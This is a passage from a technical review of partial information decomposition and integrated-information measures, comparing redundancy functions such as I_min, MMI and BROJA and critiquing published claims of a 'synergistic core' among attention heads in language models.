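The three definitions can give three different values for synergy. Suppose Y is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. X₁ switches on only when Y is 1, and X₂ switches on only when Y is 3. Each source alone gives 0.918 bits, and the two together identify Y, which takes 1.585 bits, so C is 0.252. For every outcome, the less informative source gives 0.585 bits, so I_min is 0.585 and synergy is 0.333. Under MMI, redundancy is 0.918 and synergy is 0.667. Under BROJA, synergy is 0, because Y determines both sources here, so only one joint distribution is consistent with the two relationships and the minimum equals the actual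 value of I(X₁; Y | X₂). Each value has some appeal, since identifying outcome 2 requires seeing that both sources are off, but each source separately rules out one of the other outcomes.

MMI gave the highest synergy and BROJA the lowest because of how they are defined. MMI sets redundancy as high as it can be without making any atom negative, which also maximizes synergy. BROJA gives the least synergy of any definition that has no negative atoms and makes redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target. Definitions that meet those two conditions can therefore disagree about a particular system's synergy by at most the difference between its MMI and BROJA values, which anyone can calculate.

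### XOR, a copied pair and a change of units

The neuron at the start of this section computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y = X₁ XOR X₂, each source alone gives 0 bits of information about Y, and the pair gives 1 bit. Redundancy cannot exceed the information either source gives alone, which is 0, so the whole bit is synergy under all three definitions.

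Now suppose the target is a copy of the two bits, Y = (X₁, X₂). Each source gives 1 bit and the pair gives 2, so C is 0 and synergy equals redundancy, however redundancy is defined. Seeing either bit doubles the probability of the actual outcome from 1/4 to 1/2, so each source gives 1 bit about every outcome. I_min and MMI therefore both give 1 bit of redundancy, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Under BROJA, each source has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

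| System | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Synergy: I_min and MMI | Synergy: BROJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR after recoding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copied pair is fully decomposable, since it could be two unconnected wires, each carrying a bit from its own input to its own output. Its weight graph would have an n-cut of 0, yet half of the joint information would count as synergy under I_min or MMI. High synergy under these definitions is therefore not evidence that a system is integrated, at least when the target has several components.

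Harder and colleagues (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, responded to this problem by proposing their own redundancy function. They objected that I_min treats two sources as redundant when they give the same amount of information, even if it is different information. Those who take the opposing view point out that the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 could equally be called A, B, C and D, and then nothing about the target would show that it has two components, one for each source. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, defend some redundancy in this case because both sources can rule out the same outcomes. If A occurs, for example, both rule out D.

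The last row of the table returns to XOR but replaces the units X₁ and X₂ with U₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and U₂ = X₂. This loses no information, because X₁ can be recovered as U₁ XOR U₂. The new units are also independent fair bits. But the target now equals U₁, so U₁ provides the whole bit, U₂ provides nothing, and all of the synergy has become unique information.

Choosing among these three redundancy functions cannot prevent this, since they agree both before and after the change. The recoding also works in reverse. Mixing a bit that a single unit carries with an irrelevant random bit turns it into pure synergy, as in the encrypted letter. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) defines an invariance requirement that covers recoding each source separately but not mixing sources, so even a measure that fully satisfies it can give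 a different synergy for U₁ and U₂. Synergy is always between particular units, so finding it shows that those units do not carry the information separately, though other units might.

### What a definition cannot have all at once

The disagreement over the copied pair led theorists to list the properties that a good redundancy function should have. Several results then proved that no function can have all of them. The main properties are these:

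| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | The order of the sources makes no difference. |
| Self-redundancy | The redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target. |
| Monotonicity | Adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains everything in one of the others. |
| Non-negativity | No atom is negative. |
| Identity | If the target is a copy of two sources, their redundancy is the mutual information between them. |
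| Independent identity | If the target is a copy of two independent sources, their redundancy is 0. |
| Invariance | Relabelling the values of the target, or of any one source, changes nothing. |
| Target chain rule | Redundancy about a pair of targets is the redundancy about the first plus the average redundancy about the second once the first is known. |

Rauh and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that no decomposition for three or more sources can satisfy Williams and Beer's original axioms (symmetry, self-redundancy and monotonicity) together with non-negativity and identity. In their counterexample, the three sources are two independent fair bits and their XOR, and the target is a copy of all three. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, but the target contains only 2 bits, because any two of the sources determine the third. If no atom is negative, some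 pair of sources must therefore share information about the target. But identity requires every pair to share none, because the two sources in any pair are independent and the target is a relabelled copy of that pair.

Matthias and colleagues later found that the proof does not need monotonicity and that independent identity is enough. But the step that treats the target as a relabelled pair requires invariance, which Rauh and colleagues had assumed without listing. The conflict is therefore among non-negativity, independent identity and invariance, for any system of three or more sources. It does not arise for two sources, where BROJA satisfies all three properties.

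*Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) notes that many proposed measures satisfy identity but that it is "certainly not universally accepted", so one response is to reject it. Doing so does not avoid the main theorem of Matthias and colleagues, from December 2025, which does not assume identity. They proved that no PID, even for two sources, can satisfy all of non-negativity, the target chain rule and invariance, which are familiar properties of ordinary mutual information.

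Their proof again uses two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, as sources, and the target consists of X₁ and Z = X₁ XOR X₂. The chain rule allows the redundancy to be calculated in two orders. If X₁ is taken first, the redundancy about X₁ is 0 because X₂ is independent of it. Once X₁ is known, the first source provides no further information, so the redundancy about Z is also 0. If Z is taken first, the redundancy about Z is 0 because neither source alone provides any information about it. But once Z is known, each source determines the other, so both determine X₁ and their redundancy about it is 1 bit. The total is 0 in one order and 1 bit in the other, but invariance requires the two totals to be equal.

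Only a small part of each premise is needed. Invariance can be limited to swapping the order of the target's components. Non-negativity can be replaced by the requirements that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources which each determine the target share all of it. Any two of the three full properties are compatible. Liardi and colleagues independently prove a closely related result, that the target chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's three axioms on their own.

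Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, conclude that no single formula, including ordinary addition, can recover the joint information from the atoms in every three-source system. They assume symmetry, monotonicity, self-redundancy and independent identity, and they extend independent identity to any target that is equivalent to a copy. They also require that the atoms of a system agree with those of its subsystems.

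Lyu and colleagues compare the counterexample of Rauh and colleagues, which has 2 bits of joint information, with a system built from three separate XOR triples. In the second system, source 1 holds the first bit of every triple, source 2 the second and source 3 the third. The target takes the first bit of the first triple, the second bit of the second and the third bit of the third. The target's three bits are independent, so the joint information is 3 bits. In both systems, each source gives one bit about the target, which the other two sources can also supply together. Lyu and colleagues therefore assign both systems the same atoms, which add up to 3 bits. This total matches the joint information in the second system but is 1 bit too high for the first.

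This argument appears to need a premise missing from their list, that atoms cannot be negative. Liardi and colleagues point out the same omission in a closely related proof by Lyu's group. If negative atoms are allowed, the atom for information available from every pair of sources but from no single one can be −1 in the first system and 0 in the second. With these values, both sums are correct. According to the review by Liardi and colleagues, a redundancy function by Artemy Kolchinsky satisfies the four listed axioms for any number of sources and produces negative atoms. The two systems are therefore strong evidence that non-negative atoms cannot meet all of theorists' requirements, but they do not rule out every formula.

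### Which premise each camp gives up

Every researcher who uses PID has given up at least one of these properties, knowingly or not. Matthias et al. and Liardi et al. classify the main measures by the properties each one keeps. All the measures in the table satisfy invariance.

| Redundancy function | Non-negativity | Target chain rule | Independent identity | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
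| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MMI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ince's measure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finn and Lizier's measure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared exclusions | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Without the target chain rule, results for a target with several components cannot be built up one component at a time. Liardi and colleagues warn that if an analysis builds them up this way anyway, its results will depend on the order of the components. Giving up the rule means the atoms can still be interpreted as amounts of information that someone could transmit or use.

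In measures that allow negative atoms, a negative value is interpreted as misinformation. The shared-exclusions measure, for example, defines redundancy by what two observers both know. Suppose both XOR inputs are 0 and each observer sees one of them. Both observers know that at least one input is 0. This rules out the case where both are 1 and leaves three equally likely cases, only one of which gives the correct target value, 0. The shared knowledge therefore lowers the probability of the correct value from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits.

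This interpretation is coherent, but it makes the measure a poor guide to integration. Under it, the XOR system, the copied pair and the recoded XOR all have the same synergy, 0.415 bits. Yet the first needs both sources, the second is two separate wires, and the third is a single wire beside an irrelevant bit.

A few theorists would give up invariance. Liardi and colleagues describe an argument by Daniel Chicharro that the meaning of the outcomes can matter, so a target made of two bits need not be treated like a target with four arbitrary labels. This argument suits neural networks fairly well, since two output neurons are two separate components. Matthias and colleagues still consider invariance the least negotiable of their three properties. They argue that a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

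The remaining option is to stop requiring that atoms add up. Kolchinsky defines redundancy and the combined information of the sources separately, and Lyu and colleagues measure unique information and synergy without a complete decomposition. Matthias and colleagues object that the names then lose their meaning, because any information a source provides is either available from the other source or not. If a source's redundant and unique information do not add up to its total, at least one is mislabeled.

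### More sources

With two sources, defining any one atom settles the other three. With more sources, the atoms multiply far faster than the equations that constrain them:

| Sources | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

The new atoms describe every way in which groups of sources can overlap. For example, one of the 18 atoms for three sources is the information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ or X₃ alone. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* points out that no single atom determines the rest when there are three or more sources. A redundancy function must therefore specify the overlap between groups of sources as well as between individual ones, which involves many more choices than the two-source case.

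Riedl and Rosas say a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. Even a small neural network has far more units than that. Researchers can instead calculate just the atoms that interest them, analyse pairs or triples of units and combine the results, or use a single summary such as the O-information, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy. Analysing pairs takes little computation but can miss synergy completely. For example, suppose the target is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1. The three bits together determine the target, but no pair gives any information about it, and every pairwise atom is 0 under the three main definitions.

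### Choosing a measure

Liardi and colleagues compare 19 measures against about 20 properties. BROJA has the most, with 16, and no measure has them all. Known theorems only partly explain why. For two sources, they don't rule out a measure that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms and has every other property on the list except the target chain rule, but nobody has found one.

They advise starting from the question the researcher wants to answer, and first deciding what independent sources should contribute. For example, if the sources are the present states of two components and the target is their joint future state, a researcher interested in mechanisms may expect independent components to give only unique information. The measure must then satisfy independent identity, which rules out both I_min and MMI. Non-negativity is essential if the atoms are to represent information that someone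 could transmit, but not if they describe how observations change beliefs, since those changes can be for better or worse.

Practical constraints narrow the choice further. With noisy data, a measure should be continuous, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in the atoms. Additivity helps when combining results from independent subsystems. Some measures work only for discrete variables and others only for Gaussian ones. BROJA is continuous and additive, but it handles only two sources, which is a serious drawback for networks. The review compares the measures mathematically and leaves their performance on real data to future work.

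None of these considerations comes from the network itself. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, acknowledge that researchers choose among the measures for their practical interpretation or formal properties, not because of how the system is organised. The redundancy function is therefore best treated as a reference choice to be stated with the result, like the inputs or the null model. "This pair of units has 1 bit of synergy under MMI" is a definite claim that another laboratory can check, but without "under MMI" its truth depends on which redundancy function is used, as the copied pair shows.

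### How far agreement helps

Riedl and Rosas defend using PID despite these problems. They accept that some desired properties are incompatible and that no measure is best for every purpose, but they note that many measures agree in practical cases. They also recommend checking whether a result holds under different choices. They describe one study of groups of AI agents that used both I_min and MMI.

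Agreement between those two is weak evidence, because both compare amounts of information without regard to content, and both give 1 bit of synergy for the copied pair. Comparing MMI with BROJA is a much better test, because they are the extremes among definitions that satisfy the two conditions given earlier. If both give substantial synergy, so will every definition between them.

When one source alone provides almost no information about the target, redundancy must be close to 0 under any measure with non-negative atoms, and the equations then determine the synergy. Riedl and Rosas apply this reasoning to people working with an AI system on questions that neither can answer alone. They say that MMI is an upper bound on every valid redundancy measure, so the choice of measure does not affect their estimate. This holds only if "valid" excludes measures with negative atoms. The shared-exclusions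 measure, which allows them, gives XOR a synergy of 0.415 bits instead of 1 bit, although each source alone provides no information.

The measures can also give widely different values for small systems. Lyu and colleagues compare nine measures on a system with three possible states. Both sources and the target are 0 half the time, only X₁ and the target are 1 a quarter of the time, and only X₂ and the target are 1 the remaining quarter. The synergy ranges from 0.292 to 0.689 bits, out of 1 bit of joint information. MMI and BROJA both give 0.689, and the lower values come from measures that violate at least one of the two conditions. Lyu and colleagues think the lower values are often more sensible, because each source can sometimes reveal the target by itself, yet MMI and BROJA assign neither source any unique information.

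The best-established case of agreement is for Gaussian variables, where I_min, MMI, BROJA and Harder's measure all give the same decomposition if there are two sources and the target is a single number. But the decomposition still depends on which units are chosen as the sources. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and the target is their sum plus independent Gaussian noise, also with a variance of 1. Each source alone gives 0.29 bits of information about the target and the pair gives 0.79, so all four measures find 0.5 bits of synergy. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the new sources are (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₁ − X₂)/√2. The first gives all 0.79 bits and the second gives none, so all four measures find no synergy.

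A transformer's residual stream allows this kind of rotation, so synergy between its individual coordinates depends on the axes used to describe the model, even when every redundancy function gives the same number.

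## Synergy measurements in trained networks

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) report in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* that attention heads in the middle layers of language models form a "synergistic core", while heads in the early and late layers mostly repeat each other's information. If the heads in the core carry information only jointly, the core would be a good candidate for an integrated system. However, the score used to support this claim can also be high for unrelated units.

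Earlier studies applied PID to other kinds of network. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan studied generative networks in 2017, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite that study as evidence that representations move from redundancy to synergy during training. Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) applied PID to larger networks by decomposing small samples of units. According to Riedl and Rosas, work by Proca and colleagues (2024) and others shows that synergy increases as networks learn more varied tasks, and that tasks that combine several inputs depend on synergistic neurons.

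High synergy does not always indicate a capable network. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed single neurons in a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. The two sources were the input from other neurons and the correct value from the stored pattern, and the target was the neuron's output. While the network could recall its patterns, redundancy was high and synergy was close to zero. Above about 0.14 patterns per neuron, recall failed and redundancy fell. Training each neuron to maximise redundancy raised the capacity to 1.59 patterns per neuron, but maximising the ordinary mutual information between the correct value and the output did about as well, at 1.62.

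Other researchers use "synergy" for interactions between inputs. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) measured how much image classifiers' predictions depended on the combination of an image and the random cropping or flipping applied to it. Across networks of eight depths, this measure correlated at −0.79 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. This result describes how networks use their inputs, but doesn't show whether their parts are separable.

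### Decomposing information over time

PID can have several sources but treats its target as a single block. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extended it to systems of several units that change over time. For two units, the extended method, ΦID, decomposes the mutual information between their joint present and joint future. The present can hold information redundantly, uniquely in unit 1, uniquely in unit 2 or synergistically, and so can the future, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, Un₁→Un₂ is information that only unit 1 holds now and only unit 2 will hold at the next step. Syn→Syn, or *persistent synergy*, is information that is available only from both units together, both now and at the next step.

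Mediano and colleagues give a clear example of persistent synergy. Two units hold random bits, and at every step a random process replaces them with a new pair whose sum has the same parity (odd or even). Neither unit alone gives any information about either unit's next value. Together they give 1 bit of information about the next pair, its parity, and all of it is persistent synergy.

Ordinary mutual information supplies nine equations for the 16 parts, one for each pairing of unit 1, unit 2 or both in the present with unit 1, unit 2 or both in the future. A redundancy function supplies six more, and a rule for Red→Red supplies the last. Mediano and colleagues leave both choices open. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *DIPHINE*, use the version based on minimum mutual information (MMI):

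I∩(α → β) = min I(a; b),

where a ranges over the groups of present units that α lists, and b over the groups of future units that β lists. Red lists unit 1 and unit 2 separately, Un₁ lists only unit 1, Un₂ lists only unit 2, and Syn lists the pair as one group. Each minimum is a running total that includes all the parts below it, with Red at the bottom, Un₁ and Un₂ in the middle and Syn at the top. Subtracting the lower parts leaves the part itself.

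### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied ΦID to attention heads in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and to experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, ranging from grammar correction to dialogues that show empathy, and had each model generate 100 tokens in response. At each token, they recorded the L2 norm (length) of each head's or expert's output vector. This gave each head or expert a time series of 100 values per prompt, with one time step per token.

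They then decomposed every pair of series into 16 parts and kept two, Syn→Syn to measure synergy and Red→Red to measure redundancy. They averaged both measures over prompts and over all of a head's possible partners, which gave each head one synergy value and one redundancy value. They ranked the heads by each value and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

In every model, the middle layers had the highest average rank and the early and late layers the lowest. This inverted U depends on training, not just on the transformer design. In Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from many stages of training, the earliest checkpoints had no clear pattern across layers. The inverted U appeared gradually and then stabilised.

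They also built graphs with the pairwise scores as edge weights. The synergy graphs had higher global efficiency, meaning that strong links connect most nodes by short paths, while the redundancy graphs had higher modularity. An earlier study had found the same contrast in human brains. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues regard this as a sign that brains and language models share principles of organisation.

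### Two bits that never interact

Suppose two units each hold an independent random bit and copy it to themselves at every step. They never interact, so any measure of integration should score them zero. The following calculation is not from any of the papers above, but it uses only the MMI formula.

Each unit shares 1 bit with its own future and nothing with the other's, so it shares 1 bit with the joint future. The pair shares 1 bit with each unit's future and 2 bits with the joint future. Of the 16 minimums, the one for Syn→Syn is therefore 2, eight are 1 and seven are 0. Subtracting the lower parts gives these values in bits:

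| Present | Future: Red | Future: Un₁ | Future: Un₂ | Future: Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Un₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Un₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Syn | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Red→Syn is 1 because each unit alone shares 1 bit with the joint future, which MMI counts as redundant. Un₁→Syn also has a minimum of 1, but the parts below it already include 1 bit each for Red→Syn and Un₁→Un₁, so it must be −1. Apart from Syn→Syn, four parts are 1, four are −1 and seven are 0. These add up to 0, so persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) must account for all 2 bits.

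Two units that never interact therefore have twice as much persistent synergy as the odd-or-even pair. They also have more than an interacting pair with the same total information. If unit 2 copies itself and unit 1 becomes the XOR of both units, the total is again 2 bits, but persistent synergy is only 1 bit.

This is the same problem as with the copied pair in the last section, and it arises twice in ΦID, once forwards in time and once backwards. I_min gives the same 16 values as MMI. With BROJA instead, and Red→Red set to 0, Un₁→Un₁ and Un₂→Un₂ are 1 bit each and the other values are 0, as expected.

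Galeano Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that the MMI version can produce negative parts. These may be acceptable when all 16 parts are used, because the parts still add up to the correct total. But a ranking that uses only Syn→Syn and Red→Red includes the 2 bits of synergy and omits the negative terms that offset them.

### How the excess synergy affects a ranking

This excess can change the ranking of heads because it varies with how predictable each head is. If two independent units carry a and b bits of information about their own futures, their persistent synergy is twice the smaller of a and b, and their persistent redundancy is 0. Among independent heads, those whose norms best predict their own next values would therefore rank as the most synergistic, with a tie for first place.

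Real heads are not independent, because they all process the same text. A better model is a pair of Gaussian series that never influence each other but respond partly to the same random disturbances. If each series has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, the MMI formula gives these results in bits:

| Correlation between the two heads | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|
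| 0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.77 |

Synergy exceeds redundancy in every row, although the heads never interact. Less correlated heads have more synergy and less redundancy. When all heads are equally predictable, subtracting the redundancy rank from the synergy rank therefore gives the highest scores to the heads least correlated with the rest.

The published pattern could have a similar cause. Heads in the early and late layers may respond together to each new token, while the norms of middle heads vary more independently. Training could produce this difference, so the Pythia result does not rule out this explanation. The "core" would then consist of the heads least related to the others, which is almost the opposite of an integrated system. Nobody has shown that this happens, and heads do interact, so some of the measured synergy may be genuine. Pairing a head's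 norms on one prompt with another head's norms on a different prompt would help test this, because any synergy that remained could not come from interaction between the heads.

The contrast between the graphs may have the same explanation. In the Gaussian example, synergy is a constant minus redundancy, so if redundant heads form clear groups, their synergy links would be weaker within groups than between them. This would lower the modularity of the synergy graph.

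It is also unclear which redundancy function Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. Their methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas say that the analysis used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The two functions agree about the self-copying bits but can differ elsewhere, so anyone repeating the analysis would need to know which one to use. Mediano and colleagues used a measure by Robin Ince for their examples and repeated the analyses with MMI. Ince's measure assigns no redundancy to a copied pair of independent bits, so repeating the language-model analysis with it would show how much the core depends on MMI.

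Even with the right function, persistent synergy is difficult to estimate. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that, under MMI, it is affected by errors in four or six of the nine mutual-information estimates, while Red→Red is affected by errors in only one. The ranking compares these two parts using series of only 100 tokens. Averaging over prompts and partners reduces random error but not systematic bias.

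### Ablation, noise and fine-tuning

In one test of the scores, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the highest ranked, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original model's. They gave both models the text that the original had generated, so early mistakes could not accumulate. In all four models tested, switching off heads or experts in this order changed the probabilities more than doing so in random order.

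In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of units and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic core, less when it was in random units, and least when it was in the most redundant units.

The random sets had the same number of parameters as the core, but the paper does not describe matching them by layer. Because the core is concentrated in the middle, removing it may disable most of the heads in a few neighbouring layers, while a random set takes a few heads from every layer. Layers may also differ in importance. In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) skipped whole layers and found that losing a middle layer disrupted later processing much more than losing an early or late one. However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues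 cite several studies in which middle layers were easy to remove, so the lack of matching could have worked against their hypothesis. Hod and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in image classifiers by taking their random sets from the same layer. For language models, the equivalent would be to compare high-ranked and low-ranked heads within each layer.

Even a matched comparison would show only that the high-ranked heads are important, and a head can be important without any synergy. To detect synergy, an experimenter has to compare joint and separate ablations. If a task needs both of two heads, removing either one does as much damage as removing both. If each head can do the task alone, removing one does no damage, but removing both does severe damage. If their contributions add up, the damage from removing both equals the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Removing heads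 cumulatively in a single order cannot distinguish these cases.

The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence that the ranking identifies something useful. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best accuracy on MATH. Measured by Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, the advantage was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly.

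Hedges' g divides the gap by the variation between runs, so a g of 5.0 can correspond to a modest gain in accuracy if the runs were very similar. With only five runs per condition, the estimate of 1.4 has a standard error of about 0.7. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can support. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when it changes the middle layers. Choosing heads at random from those layers would test this.

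### What one number per head leaves out

The norm of a head's output measures its length but not its direction. Suppose a head outputs a vector v for "yes" and −v for "no". Each output carries one bit, but the norm is always the same, so applying ΦID to the norm gives zero information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and suggest measures that take direction into account.

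The norm can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the norm of the vector a head computes, before an output matrix writes it to the residual stream. An analyst can adjust the weights that produce this vector to make one coordinate 10 times larger, then divide the matching output weights by 10, without changing what the head writes. If the first coordinate is rescaled this way, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0), which both have a norm of 5, become (30, 4) and (50, 0), with norms of 30.3 and 50. A head's norm can thus go from constant to varying, which may change its synergy with every other head. Taking the norm after the output matrix would avoid this particular problem.

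Treating each token as one time step also obscures how heads influence each other. A head in layer 5 can influence a head in layer 10 while the model processes a single token, but both norms then belong to the same time step. ΦID measures information that carries over to the next token, so it registers this influence only as a correlation between the heads. The text can also make norms predictable, for instance when a list repeats the same punctuation. Mediano and colleagues note that results from observed data should generally be understood as claims about prediction, and that causal claims require interventions.

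The target is the heads' next norms rather than the model's answer. Two heads might jointly determine an answer without jointly predicting their own next norms, or the reverse. The analysis also covers only pairs, so it misses information that requires three or more heads.

Ranks show which heads in a network have more synergy than others, but not how much they have. If every head had almost no synergy, some would still rank highest, and if those were in the middle layers, the network would appear to have a synergistic core. Random networks lack the layer pattern, but the ranks alone do not show whether they have less synergy in total. The comparison between models has the same limitation, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled each model's ranks to run from 0 to 1.

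### Replication, robustness and null models

The March 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues reports the same inverted U in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models given mathematical word problems. It calls persistent synergy "abstract" and persistent redundancy "memory", but otherwise calculates them in a very similar way, using the norms of head outputs, single tokens as time steps and MMI. Removing high-synergy heads again did more damage than removing random or redundant ones.

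This is at best weak independent confirmation. The study's abstract closely resembles that of the January paper, which it does not cite, and because it uses the same method, it would reproduce any bias in the original. Its new inputs do suggest that the pattern does not depend on the original 60 prompts. Zhang and colleagues also report that synergistic and redundant heads were mixed on easy science questions and formed separate clusters on hard ones, a change they call a physical phase transition. Two levels of difficulty are not enough to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual change.

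The best evidence against these doubts is that the pattern recurs across four model families and in both heads and experts, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Riedl and Rosas present the results for heads and experts as evidence that the finding holds at different levels of detail. However, the experts came from one model and the heads from others, so nobody has yet compared the two within the same network. All these analyses also rely on norms and persistent synergy, and a bias in either could explain why their results agree.

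Null models might correct part of the problem. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024) points out that PID values depend on the total mutual information, so two systems can have different amounts of synergy only because one carries more information. It proposes a null model to normalise the values, and reports that results from real neural systems are then consistent across datasets, even with different versions of PID. Without such a correction, heads with very predictable norms could score highly only because their pairs carry more information over time.

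For the synergistic core, however, a null model that matched only the total information would not be enough. The self-copying bits and the XOR pair both carry 2 bits from one step to the next, but the self-copying bits have more persistent synergy even though they never interact. The null model would also have to preserve how well each head predicts its own next norm while breaking any relation between heads, as the mismatched prompts would.

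## Integrated information and other comparisons of a whole with its parts

Another family of measures compares a whole system with all of its parts at once, instead of scoring pairs of units. Many of these measures search the possible partitions for the one that loses the least information, so the analyst doesn't have to say in advance which units belong together. This search can show that a system is integrated, because if even that partition loses a lot of information, no partition separates the units cleanly. But the analyst still chooses the units, their starting states, the timescale, how to compare the whole system with the partitioned one, and how to correct for partitions into parts of unequal size, and each of these choices can change the result.

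### O-information

The simplest comparison needs no cut. *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduced the O-information, which distinguishes systems dominated by copies of the same information from systems dominated by patterns that small groups of units do not reveal. For N units, *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) gives the formula

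Ω = (N − 2) H(all units) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all units except Xⱼ)].

A positive score means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative score means the reverse.

| System | Entropy of the whole | Calculation | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one random bit | 1 | 1×1 + 3×(1 − 1) | +1 |
| Two random bits and their XOR | 2 | 1×2 + 3×(1 − 2) | −1 |
| Both triples side by side | 3 | 4×3 + 6×(1 − 3) | 0 |
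| Six independent random bits | 6 | 4×6 + 6×(1 − 5) | 0 |

The six independent bits and the two triples have the same score, although only the triples have related parts. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism* warns that a score near zero can mean either that redundancy and synergy are both weak or that they cancel out. A network that relies heavily on joint processing could therefore get the same score as a set of unrelated units.

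The O-information needs neither a target nor a redundancy function, because every term in its formula is an ordinary entropy. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes it as more scalable than PID but without PID's fine structure. The same review notes that invertible changes to individual variables leave the score unchanged, so rescaling a ReLU neuron has no effect. Mixing units can change the score, however. If the first bit of the XOR triple is replaced with the XOR of the first two, it becomes a copy of the third, and the score rises from −1 to 0 with no loss of information. A high score doesn't require interaction, since three unconnected neurons that copy the same input bit score +1.

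### From the average cut to the weakest one

In 1994, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of brain complexity. For each group size up to half the system, the measure averages the mutual information between a group of units and the rest of the system across all groups of that size, then adds up these averages. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) identifies this measure as the starting point of integrated information theory.

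Suppose four units form two unrelated pairs, and the two units in each pair always hold the same random bit. Any single unit shares 1 bit with the other three. The system can be cut in half in three ways. One cut separates the two pairs, so the halves share 0 bits. The other two cuts split both pairs, so the halves share 2 bits. Complexity adds the average for single units to the average for halves, which gives 1 + 4/3 = 2.33 bits even though the two pairs are independent. Integrated information uses only the weakest cut, so this system would score 0.

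Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information to measure consciousness, which they believe requires a system to act as a single whole. The measure can also be used to study organisation without accepting that theory. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, take this approach. They describe several versions, the simplest of which is called whole-minus-sum. For a given partition, it is the information that the system's past state gives about its present state, minus the information that each part's past gives about that part's own present:

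I(X_past; X_now) − Σₖ I(Mₖ,past; Mₖ,now),

where Mₖ is the k-th part. Two units can be divided in only one way, so small cases are easy to calculate:

| What happens at each step | Whole | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Whole minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit keeps its own random bit | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| The units swap their random bits | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2 keeps its bit, unit 1 becomes the XOR of both | 2 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
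| Unit 1 takes a new random bit, unit 2 copies unit 1's old one | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Each unit keeps its bit, and both bits are always equal | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 |

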